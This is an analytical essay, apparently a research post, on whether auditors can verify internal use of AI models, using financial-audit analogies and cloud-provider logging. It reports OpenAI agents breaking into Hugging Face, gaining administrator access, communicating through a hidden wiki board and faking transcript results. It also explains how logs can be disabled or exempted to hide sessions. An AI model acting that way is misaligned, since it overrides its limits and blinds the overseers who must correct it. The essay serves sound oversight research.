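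California passed two further measures in 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a register and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI. The working groups have yet to write the standards, so these measures could still shape what counts as evidence. For now, there seems to be no state equivalent of the financial auditing rule that an auditor should normally get evidence about cash from whoever holds the cash.

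### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

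The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the external auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This resembles the question behind a Type 2 SOC 2 report, but it does not specify what evidence the auditor should use.

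At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They are also to announce by that date how they will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

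An auditor hired on schedule could start a month before minimum standards for the audit exist. The controls listed in the accord concern what models can do, including hacking and help with biological or chemical threats. The list does not include misuse of a model by the company's own staff, although an auditor might examine access logs while testing the listed controls.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

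Amodei had proposed closer scrutiny on 12 September, in an essay that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and they could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar offer, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

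Evaluators responded with a list of demands. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for:

- access equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data
- private conversations with staff and unfiltered contact with the board
- several evaluation organisations in each company, none of them owned by an AI developer or paid according to its findings
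- publication of findings, with only narrow and temporary redactions
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report

This kind of access would improve on a SOC 2 sample because an evaluator who can search the logs like a senior employee can choose what to look at without waiting for someone to prepare a list. In financial confirmation terms, the auditor controls the question and gets the answer more directly. But the company still writes the record and controls the people and systems that hold it, so the answer doesn't come from an independent party.

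On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

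At least two of the OpenAI projects examine the behaviour of models, not that of employees who might misuse them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six, with an agreed scope of access, who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar conduct in its models.

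Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners but argued that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By 4 December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions may prevent Apollo from determining definitively whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

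### Are these audits useful without outside evidence?

Supporters can point out that many known failures were not cover-ups. Anthropic's unlogged contractor chats and its incomplete search of transcripts, for example, both look like mistakes. An auditor can find problems like these without assuming the company is acting in bad faith. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to detect negligence, failures of basic security controls and gaps between policy and practice.

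Evaluators inside a company can also see activity that never reaches the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. On-site evaluators can talk to staff as well. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026) that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none.

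Company evidence is stronger still when the suspect is a lone engineer. The engineer may be able to delete an entry from the model server's log but may not be able to change the sign-in records, the building's door records or a colleague's memory. Several departments would have to give the same false account, and most of them would have no reason to protect the engineer. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over records, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

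Those arguments are much weaker when the suspect runs the company or administers its logs. A chief executive can give orders to several departments at once. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at the two lower levels, which they considered achievable in 2026, are unlikely to detect intentional deception. Deeper access helps only if the relevant record still exists.

Critics also doubt that evaluators will stay independent while they work alongside the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, described the arrangement to Krywko as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers from the company under review, and an evaluator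 may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Unlike a bank, which admits a debt when it confirms a balance, an evaluator who approves an access log concedes nothing against its own interest.

A favourable report could also do harm if readers take it to mean more than the evidence supports. An auditor can reasonably conclude from company records that the controls worked in the cases tested. To conclude that nobody misused an unreleased model, the auditor would also need some trace of any sessions missing from those records. Facebook's regulator had a favourable opinion on file for a period in which Facebook itself had learned of the Cambridge Analytica transfer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Applied to access logs,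 that approach would at least require a company to state whether it claims that its recorded sessions are genuine or that it has recorded them all.

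## Why does the use of a model inside the company have no outside counterparty?

When an employee queries an internal model, the company owns the model, employs the person asking and controls the server that runs it. No outsider takes part in the exchange, so none has a natural reason to record it. By contrast, when a company deposits money at a bank, the bank owes the company that sum. Both organisations record the debt, and each has a reason to object if the other gets it wrong.

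### What a bank deposit has that a query lacks

When two companies trade, each normally records the deal. *REA, Triple-Entry Accounting and Blockchain* (Ibañez, Bayer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sale, which the seller records as money it is owed and the buyer as money it owes. Each keeps its record because it needs to know what to collect or pay, not to help an auditor.

The company and its bank also have different interests in the record. If the company's books show more money than the bank holds for it, the bank will refuse to pay out the difference, and the company will complain if the bank records too little. An auditor needs confirmation from a party that keeps its own record and has no motive to mislead, and with an ordinary deposit the bank is already such a party.

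Money is also conserved, in that a payment takes from one account what it adds to another. A bank balance therefore depends on every transaction before it. If a manufacturer leaves a $500,000 withdrawal out of its books, its own figure will stay $500,000 above the bank's until someone corrects the mistake or another error cancels it. The auditor can discover that something is missing by comparing the two balances, even without knowing about the withdrawal.

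Answering a query doesn't use up or change the model's weights, so there is no running balance to check the access records against. The server does consume electricity and chip time, but the amount varies with the length of the exchange and the machine's other work. If someone deletes the record of an engineer's session, no outsider has a total that would be off by exactly one session.

Nobody is likely to complain about the missing entry either, as a saver would if a deposit disappeared from a bank's ledger. The engineer would be relieved that the session was missing from the log, and nobody else would know that they had lost anything. The victim of a later cyberattack might care a great deal about that session, but would probably have no way to connect it to the attack.

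The company's security team does want to catch a rogue engineer, so the log can serve as a second party's record in a dispute between the two. But the engineer and the security team both answer to senior managers, so the log is not an independent record if those managers ordered the session or want to hide it.

Ibañez and colleagues also describe triple-entry accounting, in which the two parties to a deal sign one shared record and a third party validates it. An AI company could collect three signatures for each internal query, from the employee, the model server and a separate logging service. The signatures would give an outsider little extra assurance if the company controlled all three signers.

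### Why missing entries are harder to find than false ones

Suppose 5% of the entries in a log are false. An auditor picks 60 at random and checks each against reliable evidence. Each pick has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The auditor will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. This holds for a log of ten thousand entries or ten million, which is why auditors can learn a lot from a small sample.

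No sample of the log, however large, can turn up a deleted entry, so the auditor has to trace events from an outside list instead. Suppose that an outsider somehow has a complete list of a million access events and that the company's log lacks ten of them. Each event on the list has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten, so an auditor who traces 60 events has about a 0.06% chance of finding a gap. Larger samples improve the odds slowly:

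| Events traced from the outside list to the log | Chance of finding at least one of the ten missing events |
|---:|---:|
| 60 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 259,000 | 95% |

If only one event were missing, as in the test case, the auditor would have to trace 950,000 events for a 95% chance of finding it. Matching the whole lists would make more sense.

A computer can quickly compare two lists of a million events if both use the same identifier for each event. If the outside list has only times and machine addresses, the computer has to work out which records match, and a wrong match could hide a deletion or falsely suggest one. But the main difficulty is getting a complete outside list.

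Part of the problem is that the missing events are rare. An auditor who samples 60 entries would miss ten false entries in a million just as easily. But false entries stay in the log, where an auditor can search for suspicious features such as night-time sessions with unreleased models, while a deleted session leaves no such features to search for.

### Events that cross the company's boundary

The argument is weaker when someone outside the company is involved. Businesses that pay to use a model often keep records of what they sent, and they have a reason to dispute a bill for queries they never made. But few customers would complain if a bill left some queries out.

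A more revealing exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The incident began as internal use of models, including one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it left records in several places outside OpenAI. It was not insider misuse, because no employee had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

| Record | Who held it | Who else could examine it |
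|---|---|---|
| Activity logs from Hugging Face's platform | Hugging Face | Forensic specialists working with Hugging Face |
| Some of the agents' own logs, left on a machine outside both companies | Hugging Face, which retrieved them | Readers of its published analysis, in summary |
| Web links in which the agents had stored code | Public link-shortening services | Anyone who found the links |
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | Three outside investigators, using copies from OpenAI |
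| Messages that the agents left for one another on an OpenAI server | OpenAI | The same three investigators, also using copies |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident publicly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, it said it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. The company could tell from its evidence what had happened to its systems, but not who was responsible.

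Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs, which it had recovered from the outside machine while fighting off the intrusion, and then compared them with its platform logs. Without the agents' logs, Hugging Face would presumably have had a much less detailed account.

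OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but did not at first connect it with the attack. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report says that an alert two days later led its staff to unexpected behaviour by models on its own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in preserved files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

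The match was persuasive because, as with a bank's reply to an auditor, two organisations had gathered evidence separately and specific items agreed. No auditor had to arrange it, because Hugging Face was the victim and had good reason to investigate.

#### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they could ask for data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The two sets overlapped and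 together held about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators tested completeness in the right direction, from the agents' message board to the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments reset.

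This was a sensible way to estimate how much was missing, but it was very unlikely to detect the deletion of one particular session. The board held roughly 63,000 messages, apart from files, so a sample of 100 had about a 0.16% chance of including any particular one. Both lists also came from OpenAI, and an event missing from both would not have shown up.

Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the message board, but they could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. OpenAI assured the investigators that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. But they found that agents had faked some of the recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

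#### What outsiders found on their own

In September, four researchers discovered a separate episode without help from OpenAI. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on a little-used German-language wiki, where the agents had shared answers to their assigned tasks. The moderator had deleted pages, but the wiki's public edit history preserved nearly everything.

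OpenAI's and METR's August reports on the Hugging Face attack did not explicitly mention the wiki. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

The wiki gave outsiders a list of events that the company did not write, which auditors of internal use usually lack. It exposed a gap in OpenAI's public disclosures, though not necessarily in its logs. Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI discovered the activity in June, when visits from addresses linked to the company preceded a sharp drop in posting.

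The outside record also had gaps. The wiki did not preserve very short edits, contained none of the agents' private reasoning, and did not directly identify who was running them. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Because Azure has many customers, the researchers also relied on the agents' names and other clues to attribute the posts to OpenAI.

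Later that month, another group found a public trail from the Hugging Face attack itself. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the group followed chains of shortened links and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched material from its own investigation, but although it had investigated carefully, it had not known about this list of links.

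The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also searched its sites for agent activity because other sites had already reported theirs. On 5 October it reported unapproved edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated, and heavy automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May (Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026)). An outsider can hold a relevant record for months without realising it, and an auditor who doesn't know which outsiders to ask will not get an answer.

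There may be no outsider to ask about incidents that stayed inside OpenAI. California sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled, but if the state's account is accurate, even an investigator with subpoena power had to rely on the company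 for the full list of incidents.

The engineer in the test case would be even harder to trace from outside than the agents were. The agents had to reach other organisations' computers to get what they wanted, but the engineer can read the model's answer on a screen without contacting anyone outside the company.

### Don't financial audits have the same gap?

An accountant might object that many items in a financial audit also have no outside counterparty. The PCAOB's AS 2310 specifically calls for outside evidence about only two kinds of asset, cash and receivables. Auditors still give an opinion on accounts that also include payroll, transfers between departments and write-downs of old machines.

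Most of these items have some connection to an outsider. Employees notice if their wages don't arrive, tax authorities receive reports of what they earned, and the money leaves through a bank. A common payroll fraud involves a "ghost employee", an invented worker whose wages go to the fraudster. No real worker exists to complain, but the bank still has a record of the payments. If the company leaves the payments out of its books, its cash balance will not match the bank's.

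Internal transfers are similar. When a company moves money between its accounts at two banks, both banks record the transfer. A transfer between two departments may leave no outside record, but one department's gain is the other's loss, so the company's total does not change. A machine's yearly write-down has no counterparty, but the auditor can recalculate it from the price on the supplier's invoice.

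Even the fallback evidence for receivables, such as later payments, purchase orders and carriers' shipping documents, often originates with a customer, bank or carrier, although the company may be the one that hands it over. An internal session with a model generates no purchase order or delivery note.

The accountant is right that an auditor can do useful work without a counterparty. But financial auditors can also ignore small errors, because their opinion concerns only misstatements large enough to matter to investors. A missing $300 taxi fare makes no difference to a company with $12.4 million in the bank. An auditor looking for insider misuse can't ignore small omissions, because a two-minute session in which a model helps someone plan an attack could matter more than the other million entries in the log.

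## Could a cloud or sign-in provider confirm who used a model?

Cloud and sign-in providers could confirm a good deal about an AI company's accounts, but usually not who sent a prompt, because the prompt goes to software that the company runs itself. When the company rents its computers, a cloud provider owns the machine that runs the model, and a sign-in provider may have checked the engineer's identity before the session. Both keep records for their own purposes, so an auditor could write to them much as a financial auditor writes to a bank.

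### What a cloud company records

The cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud publish detailed descriptions of their logs. Both treat actions on a customer's account differently from reads of the customer's files.

AWS records account actions by default, such as starting a rented machine, creating a user or changing someone's permissions. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, a customer can search the past 90 days of these actions in an "immutable" record. Changing any additional logs the customer has set up does not affect this history. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a similar record that customers cannot disable. If the engineer in the test case had started a new machine at two in the morning, the helper could not have removed the record of it.

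Copying model weights out of storage involves reading files, and the customer has much more control over whether those reads are logged. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that AWS does not log reads of individual files unless the customer asks for this and pays extra. Google Cloud also leaves such logging off for nearly all its services because the logs can be very large. Customers can turn the logging off again, on AWS by deleting the "trail" that collects the entries. Google Cloud also lets customers exempt particular accounts from logging. The example in its *Enable Data Access audit logs* is a company's internal testing accounts, which an engineer who tests unreleased models might well use.

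AWS advises customers to log reads of any storage that holds sensitive data, and a careful AI company probably logs reads of its model weights. But each log entry identifies only the account that read the file. When a model server loads the weights, it normally uses its own account, not the user's.

The engineer's prompt goes to a program that the company has installed on a rented machine. The provider's standard logs have no entry for it because it is neither an account action nor a read of a stored file.

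| Event | Does the provider record it by default? | Can the company prevent the record? | Likely result in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account action, such as starting a machine | Yes | No, but AWS's standard history covers only 90 days | No entry, if the server was already running |
| Read of a stored file | Usually not | Yes, by leaving the logging off or exempting an account | No entry, or one under the server's own account |
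| Prompt to a model server that the company runs | No | Yes, since only the company's software can record it | The only entry was in the company's log, and it is gone |

The provider would know more if it ran the model server itself. Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models for customers, and AWS lets customers log activity on those models. If an AI company ran its unreleased models through such a service, the provider would receive every request. But the company could still send all its staff's requests through one shared account, and the provider could then count the requests but not tell the employees apart.

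Account records can also reveal tampering with other logs. Customers change their logging settings through their accounts, so anyone who deletes a trail or exempts a user from logging should leave an entry that the company can't erase. An auditor could see that someone stopped recording reads at 1:50 a.m. and started again at 3:00, but could not recover the missing reads. Account records would not help if the helper deleted a line from a database that the company ran on a rented machine, because the provider would see no change of settings.

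### Why the provider's staff cannot look inside

AWS has deliberately given up the ability to check what is running on the machines it rents out. These machines run on its Nitro System, a combination of special hardware and software. AWS says that nobody can log in to the underlying computers or read the memory of a customer's machine. Its maintenance staff have to use a limited set of commands, which AWS logs, and none of these commands gives access to customers' data.

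The same restriction applies to AI chips. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to these chips. That data includes engineers' prompts. AWS (2026) has also written the restrictions into its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed its claims.

Without these restrictions, a curious or bribed employee of the provider might read a hospital's patient records or steal an AI company's weights. AWS accepts in exchange that its staff may be unable to study a rare fault on the affected machine and may have to reproduce it elsewhere with the customer's help.

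The same restrictions limit what the provider can confirm. A bank has to know the amount and the recipient to make a payment, but a cloud company can supply machines without knowing what its customers compute on them. Many customers would go elsewhere if it insisted on knowing. AWS still handles requests to start and stop machines and collects technical measurements from its equipment. Those measurements, like billing data, may indicate how busy a machine was, but they don't identify the person using it.

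Other providers may allow their staff more access. Google Cloud offers customers a log of what its employees do when they access customers' content, which implies that employees sometimes have reason to access it. But opening a customer's files to fix a fault does not give an employee a record of who has been using the customer's models.

### A letter to the provider

Suppose an auditor writes to a cloud provider that keeps the same records as AWS. The AI company has given the provider permission to answer, and fewer than 90 days have passed since the night in question. The auditor might ask:

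> Please list every account you hold for this company and its subsidiaries. For the night of 14 March, please list all actions on those accounts, including changes to logging settings, and all reads of the files that hold model weights. Please also state who sent prompts to the models running on the company's machines.

The provider could truthfully reply:

> We hold eleven accounts for the company. The attached list covers all actions on them that night and includes no changes to logging settings. The company has told us that two storage areas contain weights, and it logs reads of one of them. That log shows a single read, by a model server's account, at 6:05 p.m. We have no record of who sent prompts to the company's models.

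The provider's list of a company's accounts is useful evidence that the records are complete. On AWS, a search of the standard history covers one account in one region at a time, so if a company with eleven accounts told an auditor about only ten, the auditor would see nothing from the eleventh. The provider can find that account in its own customer records, but it can't list accounts that the company holds with another provider.

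The list of account actions is good evidence too, because the provider writes it and the company can't edit it. The provider's software also writes the log of file reads, but the company decides which reads it records. An entry is therefore strong evidence that a read happened, but if there is no entry, the logging may just have been off.

The cloud provider has no record of its own of the prompts, so on these it fails the first of the four conditions for a good confirming party. Although the auditor asked the right question and received an honest answer directly from the provider, the engineer's session is as well hidden as before. A reader of the audit report may see that the provider replied and wrongly assume that it vouched for the access log.

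The 90-day limit could also be a problem for an annual audit. If an auditor asked in December about a night in March, AWS's standard history would no longer cover it, although the company might have kept a longer record of its own.

### Reading the provider's records directly

Auditors could also read the provider's logs themselves, as financial auditors may already do with a bank's records. This would spare the provider's staff from answering letters and let auditors follow up anything odd straight away.

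Google Cloud has two read-only roles that would suit an auditor, Logs Viewer and Private Logs Viewer. Only Private Logs Viewer gives access to the records of file reads in a customer's default log store. An auditor with the Logs Viewer role could search for file reads, find none and wrongly conclude that no one had read any files.

The company's administrator grants these roles, and a grant may cover only one of the company's projects. Getting a list of accounts and projects from the provider first would help the auditor check that their login covers them all.

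Okta, which manages sign-ins for other businesses, keeps log entries for 90 days, according to its support pages, but an auditor with continuous access could copy them before they expire. Okta offers near-real-time, read-only access for purposes that include auditing. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, copies its Okta log every five minutes so that it can look further back. If an auditor made copies as often, an employee would have only a few minutes to hide an entry before it was copied, though the copies would still contain only what the provider records.

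### What two records of a sign-in revealed at Okta

Sign-in providers know more about individual employees than cloud companies do. A 2023 break-in at Okta shows how investigators can benefit from comparing a provider's sign-in records with what the customer knows.

An intruder got into the system Okta's customers use to send files to its support staff. Some of the files contained session tokens, pieces of data that prove a user has already signed in. With a stolen token, the intruder could take over an administrator's session without knowing the password. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reported that the intruder accessed files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked sessions at five of them.

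Okta's log attributed the intruder's actions to the real administrators, whose sessions were valid. The customers had information that contradicted the log. On 29 September, an IT employee at the password-manager company 1Password received an automatic email about a report of administrators requested in the employee's name. The employee had not requested it, according to 1Password's internal *Security Incident report* (2023). On 2 October, the security company BeyondTrust (2023) noticed activity by one of its administrators from an address in Malaysia, where that person had no earlier sign-ins. Each company alerted Okta the same day.

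Okta at first suspected that 1Password had been hit by malware or phishing. Okta's support log indicated that nobody had opened 1Password's file until after the attack, which seemed to rule out a leak at Okta. 1Password relied on the log and came to suspect the employee's laptop.

The log was misleading because Okta's support system recorded access to a file differently depending on how someone reached it. The intruder had gone directly to a page listing files, which produced a different type of entry from the one Okta's investigators were looking for, so they missed the downloads for 14 days. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave them an IP address that the intruder had used, and three days later they used it to find the compromised account. They did not tell BeyondTrust about the breach until 19 October. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023)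 reports that Cloudflare had by then found an attack on its own systems, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it.

Okta's account of the damage also changed. Its first copy of the support logs did not cover the intruder's final hours of activity, and a second search found more stolen files. In late November, Okta added that the intruder had taken the names and email addresses of nearly all Okta support users, as KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported.

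The comparison was valuable because Okta could see a valid session, while its customers could see that the supposed user was somewhere else or had done nothing. The case also shows that a provider can honestly give an auditor the wrong answer. When a provider reports finding no record of an event, the auditor should ask which types of entry it searched and for what period.

In the test case, however, the engineer's sign-in is genuine, so the provider's record would not reveal an impostor. Comparing that record with the company's access log might still raise a question, because the engineer would appear online at an hour when the log showed no work. But the engineer could say they were reading email.

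The sign-in record would be more useful if the company required a fresh sign-in each time someone opened a sensitive model. The provider would then have a list of sessions that the auditor could compare with the access log. That list would omit anyone who reached the model without signing in, and a company's administrators may be able to create a way to do that.

### Providers that own part of their customers

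A confirming party should also have no motive to mislead the auditor. This is harder to judge for cloud companies than for banks because several cloud companies have invested in the AI companies that rent from them.

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Microsoft bought shares at the same time. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. It also rents computers from Microsoft and uses Colossus, a cluster that its rival xAI built.

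OpenAI rents from even more providers, including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to take 457 megawatts of capacity from a smaller company, TensorWave. Microsoft has been an investor in OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a further investment of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia.

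| AI developer | Where it gets its computing | Connection with the provider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, TensorWave and others | Microsoft and Amazon are investors |
| Anthropic | Rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI's Colossus | Google, Amazon and Microsoft are investors |
| Google | Its own data centres | Its cloud business is part of the same company |
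| Meta | Its own data centres, plus rented capacity | It is its own provider for the first part |
| xAI | Its own Colossus cluster | It is its own provider |

A provider can depend on an AI company without owning any of it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts for AI computing. By its count, Oracle has about $300 billion of these contracts, all from OpenAI, so it depends on one customer more than most banks do.

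Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic doesn't control either company. But Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so Amazon would lose money if an auditor discovered serious misuse of Anthropic's models. Amazon and Google also sell competing models, which gives them some reason to want Anthropic's failings known. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

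These ties probably matter little when a provider only has to hand over an automatic log, since Amazon would risk its other customers' trust if it falsified one for Anthropic's benefit. They matter more when the provider has to use judgement, such as whether an odd pattern is worth mentioning. For AI companies that rent computing, the provider's limited knowledge of who used a model seems a bigger obstacle than its investments. When Google runs its own models on its own machines, there is no independent cloud provider to ask, and a letter from Google Cloud would be more information from the company being audited.

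### The 2024 proposal to use providers as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies a formal role in overseeing AI. It points out that few companies can supply enough computing for the most advanced models, and that these providers already collect customer data for billing and other purposes. Governments could use them somewhat as they use banks to detect money laundering.

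The paper proposed that providers protect their customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify certain facts about that use, and restrict customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably tell from data they already had whether a customer was training a large model or running one at scale, and how much computing the work used. More detailed checks, such as identifying which training data a customer had used, would require direct access to the customer's code and data.

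They also wanted the scheme to cover companies that supply their own computing, so that a large company could not avoid reporting by calling its use internal. But the records would still come from the company under scrutiny.

The proposal would have done little to expose the engineer. It focused mainly on very large jobs, and one night's conversation with a model is tiny by comparison. A provider could use the identity checks it discussed to identify the company renting the machines, but not the employee using them.

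President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already called for providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to carry this out but had not completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then place their duties on AI developers rather than cloud companies. Outside a court case or a government investigation, a provider that answered an auditor's letter today would probably do so because the AI company had agreed to it.

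## Could compute invoices and power meters reveal use that the logs leave out?

Invoices and power meters could help an auditor find a large hidden training run, but they are very unlikely to reveal one engineer's session with a model. Both records come from outsiders, since cloud providers bill for machines and electricity companies bill for power. They indicate how much computing capacity a company had. The auditor can then compare that capacity with the company's declared uses, a method called compute accounting.

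### How compute accounting works

Queries leave no running balance to check, but chip time is limited. Ten chips supply 240 chip-hours a day, and an auditor can ask the company to explain all of them:

*unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours needed for the declared uses*

Heim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for estimating how much computing a cloud customer consumed. They define a customer's "compute budget" as the capacity it rents multiplied by the rental time. Providers can calculate this from billing data, but it is only an upper limit on consumption because some of the machines may have been idle.

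*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between the computing done at a site and its declared uses. If declared uses explain nearly all the computing, nobody can have made large undeclared use of the same chips. The comparison is meant for governments checking one another's compliance with a treaty, and for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months.

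Baker and colleagues think chips are the most suitable of the AI companies' inputs for an auditor to track. High-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings that use a lot of power. Datasets and algorithms take up little physical space, so they are easy to hide. Skilled staff can work on many things besides large AI models. Heavy electricity use is easy to notice but has many other possible explanations, and the need for cooling water varies widely between data centres.

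The auditor first needs a complete count of the chips. Providers' invoices can supply the count for rented chips, as long as the auditor knows about every provider. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that a customer could avoid limits on computing by splitting its work among several providers, and suggest that providers share information to prevent this.

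For chips that the company owns, someone has to inspect the building. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped the real servers to China, then fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that carried manufacturers' labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines run. An AI company might also leave a building off its list.

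### Three ways to measure use

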